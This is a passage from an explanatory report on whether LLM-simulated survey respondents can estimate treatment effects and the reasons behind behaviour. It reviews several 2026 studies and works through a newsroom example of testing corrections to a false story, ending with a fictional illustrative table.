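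*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. It uses data from an experiment that tested 11 messages and exercises about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small, older models predicted each person's answers with errors only 7% larger than those of standard regressions fitted to human data. But their errors in the average effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors, at roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale compared with 4. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

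The prompt that best matched people's answers, which included examples from similar respondents, increased the error in the effect in 8 of 9 comparisons. Another prompt, which had the model reason from values to beliefs to behaviour, reduced the error in 8 of 9, but a researcher choosing by match alone would usually have rejected it. The simulated people were also too consistent. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 in one model's standard simulation.

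In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (May 2026), Liu, Shang and colleagues checked simulators against well-established findings. They rebuilt 12 published studies and tested 45 hypotheses on ten models, most of them small or inexpensive. When the original study had found a directional effect, the simulation showed no effect or the opposite one in 50% of comparisons. Where the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size.

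In one study, students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they themselves were. The real gap was 1.71 points, and the typical simulated gap was 0.63. Adding personal backstories to the prompts improved agreement for 15 of the 45 hypotheses and worsened it for 11, with almost no change on average.

Some of these mismatches in size may arise because the original studies overestimated the effects. Liu and colleagues list a famous framing effect as 1.05 in the original 1981 study but 0.31 in a later analysis, using roughly comparable measures. A simulated effect less than half the original size could therefore be closer to the true effect. But overestimates in the original studies can't explain the simulations' more common error, which was to exaggerate effects.

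A test also needs to include messages that had no effect, because a simulator that predicts an effect for every message will score well if the test includes only experiments that found one. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

Newer models can forecast effects quite well when asked for them directly. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models on the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's typical error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a baseline that predicted the average effect in the other papers. Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always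 predicting no effect. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the study plans were longer.

Besides the survey experiments on which GPT-4 did well, Ashokkumar and colleagues compared simulated effects with 606 real effects from 15 very large studies. The correlations were lower than in the survey experiments but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. So the poor results from small models don't show that the best models of late 2026 would fail, but they do show that researchers have to test a model's predicted effects directly, because a good match with people's answers isn't evidence that those effects are right.

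### When the reasons matter

Two studies from 2026 argue that a simulator can predict what people do and still be wrong about why. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) gives the example of two teenagers who post nothing on social media. One writes a post and deletes it for fear of being judged, while the other never thinks of posting. A simulator could correctly predict that neither will post, but changing who can see posts might help only the first. Similarly, a pregnant woman may miss an automated health call because she shares a phone or because she distrusts the caller, and each problem needs a different solution.

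Kim and Boggust accept that matching behaviour is enough if the researcher only wants a prediction. The reasons behind the behaviour matter when someone uses the simulation to explain it, find out what is stopping people or decide what to change. Their paper makes an argument and doesn't test any simulators.

Pandey and Jajoo (2026) ran a small test in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, asking 94 Indian women to rate three sunscreen products and explain their ratings. A language model that did not see the ratings turned each explanation into a list of reasons for or against buying, such as price or trust in the product's claims. Adding these reasons to a statistical model that predicted whether someone would buy lowered its average error from 0.86 to 0.63 points on a five-point scale.

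Simulated reasons increased the error. On 30 difficult cases, it was 1.28 with the women's own reasons, 1.76 with no reasons and 2.28 with simulated ones. The simulated reasons often repeated the product's advertising. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulator might list natural ingredients as a reason to buy. The women explained their ratings after giving them, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. Their explanations would then help predict the ratings without having caused them.

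### A newsroom tests a correction

Suppose a newsroom has published the gum story, learned that it is false and drafted three corrections. The target is the people who read the original story, and the quantity is how much each correction changes the share of them who believe it. The newsroom should also measure their belief in some true stories, because *Fact-check?* (2026) cites experiments in which fact-checking and similar measures reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible.

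For the pilot, the newsroom should ask readers what they believe before showing half of them a correction. Simulations depend heavily on these starting beliefs, as Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. In their study, 391 people in Britain gave their views on topics such as universal basic income before and after reading three Reddit comments. None of the six models could infer people's starting views from their demographics and personality. When the prompt included people's real starting views, five of the six showed no clear overall bias in either direction, but they still changed their simulated readers' minds too often and by too little. The study covered matters of opinion, so correcting a false story could work differently.

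A small pilot can't measure the effect of a correction precisely. With 100 readers in each group and about half believing the story, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 14 points. A real drop of 10 points could easily go undetected. With 1,000 readers in each group, the margin is about 4 points. The newsroom could therefore use a simulator to choose the most promising of the three drafts, then test that one on more real readers.

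The newsroom should measure the error in the simulator's predicted change. It should compare the simulator with the same model run without personas and with two simple baselines, one that assumes nobody changes their mind and one that assumes each correction has the average effect of the newsroom's past corrections. To check whether the simulator has information about readers beyond which stories are true, the newsroom can add a baseline that assigns every true story the pilot's average belief in true stories and every false story the average belief in false ones. It should test them all on past corrections that nobody used to write the prompt, preferably ones too recent to be in the model's training data.

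The newsroom can also check the simulator against existing research. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) cites studies which found that corrections work on supporters of different parties and seldom backfire. If a simulator predicts that one party's supporters will believe the story more after reading the correction, the newsroom should first suspect that the simulator is wrong. To find out why some readers reject the correction, the newsroom should ask the pilot readers, since a simulated reader may only repeat the correction's own arguments.

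The newsroom's results should keep veracity and predicted belief in separate columns, as in this fictional example.

| Story | Fact-checkers' verdict | Model's own verdict | Predicted belief without the correction | Predicted belief with the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years | False | False | 55% | 40% |
| Bananas are slightly radioactive | True | True | 40% | 34% |

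The model judged both stories correctly, but that gives the editor no reason to trust the last two columns, which must be checked separately for accuracy on past corrections. The editor also needs the figures for each story, because discernment alone makes the correction look like a success. Discernment rises from −15 to −6 points, but the separate figures show that the correction would also make 6% of readers stop believing something true.
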